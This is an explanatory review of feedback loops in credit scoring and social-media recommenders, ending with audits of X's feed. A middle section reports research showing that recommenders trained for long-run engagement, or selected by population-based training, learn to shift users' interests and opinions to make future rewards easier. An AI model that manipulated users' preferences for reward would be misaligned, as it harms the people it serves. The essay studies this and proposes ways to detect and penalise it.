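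The researchers considered two possible sources of this noise. The first, modelling bias, arises when a formula fitted mainly to majority borrowers doesn't suit other people. To test for it, they built their own models from as many as 219 items in the credit reports, then trained a separate model for each group or gave the smaller group more weight. Neither step closed much of the gap in accuracy. The second, data bias, arises when the reports themselves contain less useful information about some applicants, and a better algorithm cannot supply what is missing. Minority and low-income applicants tend to have fewer loans on file, shorter histories, more past defaults or fewer kinds of credit, and these differences explained roughly half of the gap.

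Blattner and Nelson estimate that if credit scores were equally precise for all groups, the gaps in mortgage approval rates would shrink by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people to whom lending makes economic sense.

Being refused a loan can keep a person's credit file thin, which can lead to another refusal. Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis". They suggest it as a mechanism but don't track it over time, so their study measures the noise in credit scores, not the feedback loop. Blattner told Stanford Graduate School of Business that lenders could break the cycle by approving some people with relatively low scores and seeing who repays.

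### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Reject inference is a cheaper alternative, in which engineers estimate how rejected loan applicants would have repaid and use those estimates in training. Most studies have tested such methods on accepted borrowers, whose repayments can't show whether the estimates for rejected applicants are right. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could test them much better because the online lender Monedo had granted 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. In this sample, 66 per cent of borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 per cent of those Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

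They trained models with nine correction methods and one model that ignored refused applicants. The table shows how often loans would have gone bad if the lender had used each model to approve the safest 20 to 40 per cent of applicants.

| Method | Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans per 1,000 approved |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Leaves them out | 239 |
| All bad | Counts every one as a default | 314 |
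| Hard cut-off | Scores them with a model trained on accepted borrowers, and counts those above a set risk as defaults | 246 |
| Parcelling | Sorts them into bands of risk and assigns defaults within each band at an assumed rate | 240 |
| Reweighting | Leaves them out, but gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them | 235 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Adds only those whose outcome the model can guess with confidence | 221 |

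Only four of the nine methods had a better average rank across four performance measures than no correction. The best was bias-aware self-learning, which Kozodoi and colleagues had designed. It first discards refused applicants who are very unlike accepted borrowers, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are almost identical, because they add little. A simple model then labels the clearest of the remaining cases, and the process repeats until performance stops improving. Compared with no correction, this method led to 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000, worth at most about two cents per dollar lent. The researchers still describe the potential of reject inference as modest.

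They found a larger benefit in correcting how lenders test their models. Testing on accepted borrowers makes a model look too good, because earlier models have removed most of the difficult cases. In their simulation, such a test predicted that 1.4 per cent of approved loans would go bad, but the real figure among new applicants was about 21 per cent. They instead used old credit scores to draw possible outcomes for the refused applicants, calculated the model's performance, and averaged the results over many draws. With the Monedo data, choosing the approval rate by this method raised the estimated return by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent.

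Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing outcomes more rigorously with a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on approval. Such variables are hard to find in lending. Bücker (2026) points out in *The price of a weak shadow variable* that a lender trying to predict repayment will base approvals on any characteristic that helps, which disqualifies it as a shadow variable. Bücker re-examined two credit data sets and found no usable shadow variable in either.

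Reject inference can also reproduce past unfairness. If a lender used to refuse too many people from one group, a method that treats refusal as a sign of risk will add many invented defaults from that group to the training data. The conference abstract *Reject Inference* raises this concern. It also reports that researchers still disagree about whether the methods work, and that some attribute any benefit to chance.

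### Retraining on accepted borrowers

Lenders that do nothing about the missing outcomes may not notice a problem, because their own statistics can improve. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) simulated a bank with data from Taiwan, China and the United States. The bank began with a random sample of clients. In each later round, it added only the new applicants its model accepted, then retrained the model. The study compared this bank with an "oracle" that learned everyone's outcome.

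In almost every case, the bank's accuracy, or share of correct predictions, fell over time. But its recall, here the share of good borrowers the model accepts, rose steadily, and its precision, the share of accepted borrowers who repay, stayed level or improved slightly. Scarone and Baeza-Yates call this an illusion because a manager looking at recall and precision would think the system was improving.

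Their explanation is that the records stop gaining refused applicants after the first round. Suppose a bank starts with 1,000 people, half of whom would repay, and its model accepts 400 of the good borrowers and 150 of the bad ones. Recall is 80 per cent, precision 73 per cent and accuracy 75 per cent. The bank then adds 1,100 accepted borrowers, of whom 800 repay. Measured on the enlarged records, recall rises to 92 per cent, precision stays at 73 per cent and accuracy falls to 74 per cent, although the model has not changed. Recall rises because the good borrowers the model wrongly refused in the second round are missing from the count. The bad borrowers it correctly refused are also missing, which lowers accuracy, so the falling accuracy in the simulation doesn't prove that the bank's model became worse at judging new applicants.

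Kozodoi and colleagues tested their simulated lender on a representative sample of applicants. Across 500 rounds of lending and retraining, its model improved as the data accumulated. But the loans it approved went bad about six percentage points more often, on average, than those approved by a model that also knew the outcomes of refused applicants. Bias-aware self-learning closed about a quarter of this gap. In this simulation, missing outcomes limited how much the model improved but did not make it steadily worse.

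In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the stable model as its settings allow. The stable model is the one that retraining on everyone's outcomes would reach. This can happen even if the model doesn't affect anyone's behaviour.

The proof uses an example of 100 loan applicants, all of whom would repay. Ten have a certain trait and 90 do not. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to a fixed maximum. At θ = 0, the model gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of repaying. A higher θ raises the prediction for the ten and lowers it for the 90. If the lender could see all 100 outcomes, retraining would set θ to 0, because any higher value makes the predictions worse for 90 of the 100 applicants.

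Now suppose the lender starts with θ slightly above 0 and approves anyone with at least a 50 per cent predicted chance of repaying. Only the ten qualify, and they all repay, so retraining on their records pushes θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model now gives the other 90 less than a 1 per cent chance of repaying, although all of them would have repaid. Further retraining does not change θ, so an engineer who checked for stability using only accepted borrowers would find nothing wrong.

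The example is deliberately extreme, with a model too restricted to predict repayment for everybody even with complete data. The example shows that retraining on accepted borrowers is not guaranteed to work in general, but it doesn't show that real credit models become this inaccurate.

Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a safer way to retrain. The model learns from the real outcomes of accepted borrowers. For refused applicants, it is trained for the worst case within a range of possible repayment rates. The range is based on the assumption that similar people repay at similar rates. For example, if accepted applicants at a certain score repay 50 per cent of the time, and the rate can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of score, refused applicants one unit lower would repay between 35 and 65 per cent of the time.

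The researchers tested this in a lending simulation based on American credit scores, in which the bank's decisions also changed applicants' scores. After 400 rounds, the average range for refused applicants had narrowed to between 16 and 24 per cent. The method came closer to the stable model than any alternative they tried, including training on accepted borrowers alone. But in the main experiments they gave the method the correct limit on how fast repayment rates change with the score, which a real lender could not work out from accepted borrowers alone. In another experiment, they estimated the limit by accepting a small number of applicants at random.

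## Models in which recommendations move opinions

The gaps in a lender's records distort its picture of borrowers, but they don't by themselves change anybody's finances. Critics of political feeds worry about influence on the people who read them. Their argument that personalised feeds cause extremisation, moving individual opinions away from the middle, has four premises:

1. Content moves the opinions of the people who see it.
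2. The recommender picks content that fits the user's present opinion.
3. The content it picks is more extreme than the user.
4. The small movements add up.

A simple rule shows how these fit together. Put opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, and let each item move the user a fraction α of the way towards its own position:

new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × content

Suppose α is 0.1 and two users start at +0.1 and −0.1. The feed always shows each user the nearer extreme. The user at +0.1 moves to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 after one item and to 0.271 after two. After ten items, the users are at about +0.69 and −0.69, and the gap between them has grown from 0.2 to almost 1.4.

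If the feed instead shows each user content that matches their opinion exactly, neither opinion changes, however long they scroll. A feed can therefore personalise perfectly without making anybody more extreme. If the content is always 0.1 more extreme than the user, ten items move the first user only from +0.1 to +0.2. If the most extreme content on each side sits at 0.5, ten items move that user to +0.36, and no number of items will move them past +0.5. The shift towards extremes depends on the assumption that the feed shows people content more extreme than their own opinions.

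### More clicks, more distortion

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, worked through the argument for a single user of a news site. Their rule adds a pull back towards the opinion she held at the start:

new opinion = a × initial opinion + b × current opinion + c × article

The three weights add up to 1. Each article takes one of two sides, +1 or −1, and the user clicks on it with probability ½ + ½ × opinion × article. A user with an opinion of +0.3 clicks on 65 per cent of the +1 articles and 35 per cent of the −1 articles. The site mostly shows articles from the side with the higher click rate so far, but includes a small share from the other side as exploration. Each headline moves the user's opinion whether or not she clicks, so her preference for her own side affects her opinion only through which articles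 the site shows her.

In one of their settings, a and c are both 0.15 and b is 0.7. For a user who starts at +0.3 and whose feed settles on +1 articles, their formulas give these long-run averages:

| Articles from the other side | Average opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | +0.60 | 77 per cent |
| 25 per cent | +0.40 | 60 per cent |
| 50 per cent (a random feed) | +0.15 | 50 per cent |

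Clicks and the distortion of opinion rise together because a user with a stronger opinion clicks more reliably on articles from her own side. Rossi and colleagues derive an equation that links the gain in clicks to the shift in opinion and does not include the amount of exploration. In this model, a site can therefore reduce the distortion by exploring more, but it loses clicks as a result.

The feed can also settle on the side opposite the user's initial opinion. With these weights, the analysis allows either outcome for anyone who starts between −0.9 and +0.9, so a few early clicks can greatly affect the result. If the user at +0.3 ends up with mostly −1 articles, her opinion averages −0.3, which is on the other side but no more extreme.

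### Where the more extreme content comes from

The site in Rossi's model has no moderate articles to offer, so the model assumes the condition that extremisation depends on. In a model with a full range of content, much of the result depends on how the researchers define a good match.

Rossi's click formula multiplies the user's opinion by the article's position. Suppose a site had articles at every position and users still clicked according to this formula. A user at +0.1 would click on an article at +0.1 with probability 50.5 per cent and on one at +1 with probability 55 per cent, so the site would get the most clicks by showing her the article at +1. If the chance of a click instead fell with the distance between article and user, the article at +0.1 would get the most clicks, and it wouldn't change her opinion. Matrix factorisation, which infers hidden traits of users and items, also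 multiplies user traits by item traits. It could therefore favour extreme posts for mild partisans, but only if one of the traits it infers corresponds to how extreme a post is.

*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) used distance and allowed content anywhere on the scale. In one simulation, the initial opinions of 5,000 users were spread evenly between 0 and 2, while most of the content lay close to 0. After 50 steps, most users had moved down the scale, towards the content. The same kind of loop can therefore pull people towards the middle if most of the content is there.

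In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) varied the number of positions on offer. They simulated 500 users of a video app over 1,000 rounds and repeated each run 50 times. In the model, users tend to like videos close to their own opinion, and they watch a video for longer if it takes a strong position on their side. The recommender combines each user's past likes and viewing time with each video's recent popularity among all users.

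With only two positions, −1 and +1, the population moved strongly towards both ends. Adding a neutral position reversed the result, because neutral content went viral and drew opinions towards the middle. Polarisation fell with three to nine positions. With 11 or more, most users got content close to their initial opinions, and their opinions changed little.

Opinions moved apart when popularity counted for less than half of the recommender's score, but when it counted for more than half, a single position, usually a neutral one, tended to spread to everyone. This moderating effect depends partly on the model's design, in which everyone watches half of a neutral video, whatever their opinion, and the recommender measures popularity across the whole population. Davidson and Ye note that if a recommender grouped similar users together, different positions might go viral in different groups.

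### Interests that never settle

A related group of models follows people's interest in particular items instead of their position on a political scale. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked when such interests settle down and when they run away. In their simplest version, each showing of an item changes the user's interest in it as follows:

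new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is above 0, interest rises or falls without limit unless it starts exactly at −b/k. For example, if b = 0 and interest starts at 0.5, 50 showings raise it to about 59 when k = 0.1 and reduce it to less than 0.003 when k = −0.1. The opinion rule with α = 0.1 has k = −0.1, so the opinion settles at the position of the content.

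Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they drift arbitrarily far from where they began. They proved that this can happen under mild conditions when users respond partly at random. Roughly, it happens if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. Interest then eventually passes any limit, though it may come back. If each step is also limited in size, and strong likes and dislikes grow by at least a fixed amount on average, interest drifts without limit in one direction and does not return.

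In this theory, the user's own responses determine whether interests degenerate, and the recommender affects how fast. In a simulation, a user sees five items at a time from a pool of 100. Clicking an item raises the user's interest in it, and seeing it without clicking lowers that interest. Interests degenerated under all five recommenders, even one that chose items at random, which was by far the slowest.

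Exploration usually slows the drift in a user's interests, but it can speed it up. A recommender with exact information about the user's current interests keeps showing the current favourites. With a little randomness, it also shows other items, and those in which interest grows faster rise to the top of the list. In the simulation, small amounts of randomness sped up the drift and larger amounts slowed it again.

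A platform can avoid this feedback loop by steadily adding new items, which lets it limit how often it shows each one. In the worst case, the pool must grow at least in proportion to time, or the platform will end up showing some item an unlimited number of times. But an "item" in the theory can also be a whole category. If a user is interested in anti-immigration videos in general, a new upload on the subject does not count as a new item.

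Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), most of them at Facebook, objected in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that Jiang's items are unrelated, whereas a real recommender uses a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. They therefore studied matrix factorisation. They assumed that users drift towards what they see, so that a user likes an item slightly more than predicted if the recommender gives it a positive score, and slightly less if the score is negative.

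In their formula, the drift is strong for mild preferences and fades as preferences become firmer. With a sensitivity setting of 0.5, when the recommender predicts a 62 per cent chance that a user will like a video, the true chance is 79 per cent. When it predicts 88 per cent, the true chance is only half a percentage point higher than the prediction. Each time the recommender raises its estimate, the user's true chance of liking the video rises above it again.

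Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the process has only one resting point, a user with no preferences, and that this point is unstable. For any other user, the recommender's estimate of their preferences becomes stronger with every update. If the items' traits are standardised and uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero. In the earlier example of keen and reluctant viewers, retraining caught up with them at 75 per cent. Here it never catches up, because the researchers assumed that the user's liking always stays ahead of the latest prediction. They did not measure whether real users drift in this way.

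Their simulations also suggest how a recommender might lead users to rare content. The researchers simulated 100,000 items, a small share of which represented objectionable material, and users inclined to like that material. The recommender showed these users more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1 per cent of the items. Ordinary items that resembled the objectionable material helped lead users to it.

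Facebook then ran a three-week trial with about 37,000 real users in each of two groups. Videos with borderline nudity had made up, on average, more than a quarter of the videos these users saw over a week. For one group, Facebook cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. This group saw progressively fewer of them than the other, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. So weakening a loop may not always reduce engagement, as it does in Rossi's model. But the trial did not involve politics or measure whether users' tastes had changed.

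### Surveys that miss individual changes

Even large changes in individual opinions may not show up in a population survey. Lanzetti and colleagues give an example in which opinions follow a bell curve. The feed picks a position for each person at random from the same bell curve and keeps showing it to them. If people have no lasting attachment to their initial opinions, everyone ends up at the position they were shown. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the average person moves by about 1.1 points, but the population still has the same bell curve. If initial opinions keep a tenth of the weight, the average person moves by about 1 point, and the standard deviation falls only to 0.91.

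A pollster who questioned a new sample every year would see little or no change, but interviewing the same people each time would reveal that individuals had changed their opinions. The example does not show opinions becoming more extreme, since as many people move towards the middle as away from it. Its feed also ignores users' reactions. In simulations with a feed that did respond to users, Lanzetti and colleagues found a similar mismatch between individual and overall change. The mismatch disappeared as people's attachment to their initial opinions grew.

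The starting distribution of opinions also matters. Davidson and Ye compared a neutral population, with most people near the middle, and one already split into two camps. With 21 positions on offer and a recommender that strongly favoured whatever had worked before, the neutral population's average squared opinion, their measure of radicalisation, rose by 69 per cent, while the split population became slightly less extreme.

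Davidson and Ye conclude that neutral populations are more vulnerable, but the percentages compare populations with different starting points. The neutral population moved more, yet ended up less extreme than the split population was at the start. Its average squared opinion rose from about 0.14 to 0.24, while the split population started at 0.27.

### When it pays to change the user

In most of these models, the recommender is designed to get immediate reactions, and any change in opinion is a by-product. Engineers can instead use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward, with engagement over many rounds as the reward. The system may then get more reward by changing the user's opinions.

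Suppose a recommender shows a user one item in each of ten rounds. Local news gets a click 60 per cent of the time, or six clicks on average. Angry political posts get a click 40 per cent of the time in the first three rounds, but the user then develops a taste for them and clicks 80 per cent of the time in the other seven, for an average total of 6.8 clicks. A recommender that maximises the next click chooses local news, but one trained to maximise the ten-round total chooses the political posts, even though nobody instructed it to change the user's taste.

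Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how a training method can lead an algorithm to change its own input data, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. A news site can cause such a shift by changing its readers' interests or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Either change could make the site's predictions more accurate. An incentive to cause such changes may therefore exist even when engineers want only good predictions, but it stays hidden if the training method gives the model no way to learn from the later benefits.

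The researchers tested this with a small task in which a model predicts two numbers. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training almost never led models to exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The models now often made less accurate guesses for one number to make the other easier to predict, especially when the population was large, even though the definition of an error had not changed. One reason is that the selection step can compare models over a longer period, which favours those that have made their own future task easier.

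Krueger and colleagues also built a simple simulation of a news site. Showing an article always increased a reader's interest in the topic, and readers came back more often if they liked the top article. Selection among 20 recommenders improved the accuracy of predictions, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The researchers stress that they built the change in interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it. Selection did so only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate.

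The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each recommender between separate copies of the site, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small task but not on the news site.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that the problem comes from the structure of the recommendation task. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Her hidden interests therefore affect the recommender's future success, and its recommendations may in turn affect those interests. This creates a causal path from a recommendation to the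 user's opinions, then to later clicks and the recommender's reward. They call it user tampering when a recommender learns to exploit this path.

In one simulation of a political feed, a standard reinforcement-learning method called Q-learning consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations. Later recommendations that matched the new opinions then succeeded more often. The simulation was much smaller than a real platform. The causal argument also shows only that changing users' opinions can make later recommendations more successful, not how large the effect is. If posts hardly move opinions, the effect will be small.

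Researchers disagree about how far platforms have adopted reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to build it into their systems. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe it as still largely experimental and not widely deployed. X's published formula adds up the predicted reactions to a single post and does not include engagement over later visits.

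### Checking a recommender before launch

In simulations from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender optimised only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree, so leaving out the long-run reward would not be enough to prevent influence.

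Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms estimate such effects before they launch a new recommender. Engineers first train a model on past recommendations and what users chose from them, to learn how preferences tend to change. They then use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would change under the new recommender. Finally, they compare the result with "safe shifts", meaning changes they are willing to trust. These could be no change at all, or the change that would occur under random recommendations, which the researchers treat as an approximation to having no recommender.

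For each item a user chooses under the new recommender, the comparison takes the item's value to her now and subtracts the value it would have had to her after a safe shift. If she now values a video at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.5 after a safe shift, the difference of 0.4 counts against the recommender. Engineers can also use the total of these differences as a penalty in training. In the simulations, the long-run recommender scored 35 per cent worse on this measure than the one aimed at immediate engagement, which in turn scored 40 per cent worse than a recommender trained with the penalty.

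The method relies on an assumption about how users choose between items, and it requires logs from varied recommenders to predict the effects of a new one. Choosing a baseline is harder. Even a random feed influences users, and in Rossi's model it moves the user from +0.3 to +0.15. A baseline of no change would penalise a feed whose readers changed their minds because of good evidence. Krueger and colleagues think it is often better for a system to have no incentive to change people than to have an incentive to keep them the same. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence real recommenders have.

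### How far real opinions might move

The models differ in how easily content persuades people, and some settings make users extremely easy to persuade. With Davidson and Ye's main settings, a single video at +1 moves a user from +0.1 to about +0.60. When they repeated their simulations with users who were much harder to influence, they found similar patterns but smaller effects. Rossi's model can also represent users who resist influence. If the initial opinion gets a weight of 0.25 and each article only 0.05, the user who starts at +0.3 ends at +0.40 instead of +0.60.

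Davidson and Ye mention models with a backfire effect, in which exposure to an opposing view can push people away from it. If real people react this way, showing users more opposing views could make their opinions more extreme, and the random feed in Rossi's model might no longer moderate opinions.

A feed also may not select posts that fit the user's opinion. The models generally treat engagement as a sign of agreement, but people also reply to posts they dislike. In August 2026, X's formula gave a reply ten times the weight of a like. A feed that shows people their opponents' posts to provoke replies would work differently from any of these models.

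Most of the models leave out friends, family, other media and events, which could affect whether small movements in opinion add up. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that the feed is the only new influence on the user in their model. They cite research on Facebook suggesting that people's social connections filter political content more than the algorithm does.

A steady pull from outside the feed can stop a user's opinion before it reaches the extreme. Suppose a user following the simple rule with α = 0.1 is also pulled back, equally strongly, towards her initial opinion of +0.1. However long she scrolls, her opinion never passes +0.55, halfway between her starting point and the extreme. If the outside pull is three times as strong as the feed's, her opinion levels off at about +0.33.

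The researchers chose the strength of persuasion in these models instead of estimating it from real users' opinions. If α were 0.001, ten extreme posts would move the user only from +0.1 to +0.109, a change that a survey would hardly detect. She would still reach +0.69 after about 1,050 posts if nothing outside the feed influenced her, but she would never get past +0.18 if an outside pull were ten times as strong as the feed's. A tiny effect per post can therefore produce either a large or a small effect in the long run, depending on how strongly the rest of the user's life pulls her back.

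## What political feeds amplify, and how the people who post respond

In most models where feeds push people to extremes, the feed shows them posts more extreme than their own opinions. Researchers can check whether real feeds do this by auditing them. An audit compares the posts that the ranking algorithm shows people with the posts they would otherwise have seen, so it doesn't require measuring anyone's opinions. Twitter, now X, suits such audits because users can switch between a ranked feed and a chronological one.

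### Choosing a baseline

Auditors usually express amplification as a percentage:

amplification = (share of the ranked feed ÷ share of the baseline feed − 1) × 100

If toxic posts make up 4 per cent of a chronological feed and 6 per cent of the ranked one, ranking amplifies them by 50 per cent, though the user sees only two more in every 100 posts. If political posts rise from 40 to 44 per cent of the feed, ranking amplifies them by only 10 per cent, but the user sees four more in every 100.

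The result also depends on the baseline. X's chronological feed, Following, shows only posts from accounts the user follows, while the For You feed adds posts from other accounts. Comparing the two therefore measures the combined effect of ranking and a wider choice of posts. A chronological feed also favours accounts that post often, such as news agencies, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

Earlier ranking also affects the chronological feed used as the baseline. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that people tend to follow accounts the ranked feed has shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. A comparison made on a single day can miss this part of the algorithm's influence.

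Twitter took part in one of the largest audits, a study of about two million people by Huszár and colleagues (2022). It used a randomly chosen group of users whom the company had long kept on a chronological feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about Twitter at that time, but Elon Musk has since bought the company and its engineers have replaced the ranking model.

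### Hostile posts that readers say they don't want

Milli and colleagues audited the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, mixed together in random order.

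The researchers report differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely results vary within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The ranked tweets were more partisan than the chronological ones and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 overall and 0.75 among political tweets.

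After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. These are immediate reactions to individual tweets, and they may not last. Readers also felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back.

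For each tweet, the survey also asked people whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Engineers who looked only at time spent would have concluded that users liked the political posts they were getting.

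The researchers built a third feed from the same 20 or so tweets to see what users might have chosen for themselves. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the ranked feed.

Almost all of the improvement came from removing the other side's tweets, including those that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before, so ranking by stated preference could create an echo chamber. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was very small, and Twitter's algorithm had selected about half of it. With more tweets available,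 people might have picked civil ones from their opponents.

### Clicks, wishes and regrets

A platform that ranks by engagement treats a click as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Two more studies cast doubt on this assumption. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and the resulting order of posts did not correlate with the engagement-based order. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts they thought an ideal feed should put first.

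What people say they want is also an imperfect guide, because they may give the answer that sounds respectable or enjoy things they would not ask for. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more. But they felt that the recommendations based on what they ideally wanted were a better use of their time, and these made them more willing to pay for the service and to use it again. A platform that recommends what people actually want could therefore get more clicks at first but lose some of its users later.

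The effect of ranking by stated preference also depends on the type of group. Earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues found the reverse for political groups. They suggest that people may prefer their own political side deliberately, not just by reflex, in which case asking users to reflect would not remove the preference.

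### An angry reply counts as interest

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared people's feeds with what they say they care about. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, measured how much importance each gave to 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and collected both of their feeds through a browser extension. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers avoided the problem of strangers' posts by considering only posts from accounts that the person followed. They measured which of these posts the algorithm was more likely to promote into the For You feed.

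The table shows how closely different kinds of posts matched people's own values. A correlation of 1 means the values rank in the same order in the posts as they do for the people, and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Posts compared with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
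| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but the algorithm tends to promote the posts that fit those values least, especially for Democrats. In a second study, the figure for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

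Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain the mismatch. Suppose someone writes an angry reply to a post that offends her. The ranking model counts the reply as engagement and raises its estimate of how likely she is to reply to similar posts. Because replies carry a high weight, those posts move up her feed, and she sees more posts that make her angry.

X's published weights show how this could happen. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in 2023 X gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5 and a predicted like a weight of 0.5. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking an agreeable post and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. For an infuriating post, both chances are 1 per cent. Counting only likes and replies, the agreeable post scores 0.1175 and the infuriating one 0.14, so the infuriating post ranks higher even though the user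 is ten times less likely to like it.

With the August 2026 weights of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, the agreeable post scores 0.075 and the infuriating post 0.055. But if the user argues with a few such infuriating posts and the model doubles its estimate of the chance of a reply to 2 per cent, the infuriating post scores 0.105 and ranks first again. Lowering the reply weight makes the loop harder to start but does not prevent it.

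Epstein and colleagues measured which posts the algorithm promoted and which posts people replied to, but they did not observe anyone's feed changing after an angry reply. They recorded the replies during the 24 hours after collecting the feeds, so these replies can't have caused the mismatch in those feeds. The sample of replies was also small. The data on individual reactions contain 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of reactions, which suggests about 65 replies. The researchers call for a causal test with more data.

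The likes and reposts in the study mostly went to posts that matched people's values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the study when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave better support for the reply loop when he responded to the study in August 2026. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger, and that angry replies had led people to see more of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that X had changed this a month earlier by boosting the reply predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. His account describes the same mechanism, but it is an insider's statement rather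 than a published measurement.

Replies aren't always angry. Li and Gao treat them as a sign of thought, because a reply takes more effort than a like. In their data from the 2024 American election, they compared tweets with the same total engagement. Replies made up 46 per cent of the engagement with tweets that linked to credible sources, and 33 per cent for those that linked to less credible ones. Because angry and considered replies have the same weight, lowering it might reduce ragebait but also take away an advantage of credible sources.

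### A general tilt or a personal loop

If personalisation caused the political slant of feeds, left-leaning users should see more left-leaning posts in the ranked feed, and right-leaning users more right-leaning ones. Morosini, Cen and colleagues tested this in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), with 1,120 artificial users of X, from 5 November 2024, the day of the American presidential election, to 28 November.

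The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with a political outlook, age, gender, home and education drawn from survey and census data. The language model GPT-4o operated 80 accounts for each persona. Every account was scheduled to browse each feed four times a day, for about ten minutes each time. The model could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The personas stayed fixed throughout, which avoids a problem with studying human users, whose political behaviour online may reflect what the feed has shown them.

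Altogether, the accounts received more than 200,000 posts. The table shows each kind of post's share of the chronological feed, followed by its amplification in the ranked feed. Asterisks mark amplification too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +18% | +9% |
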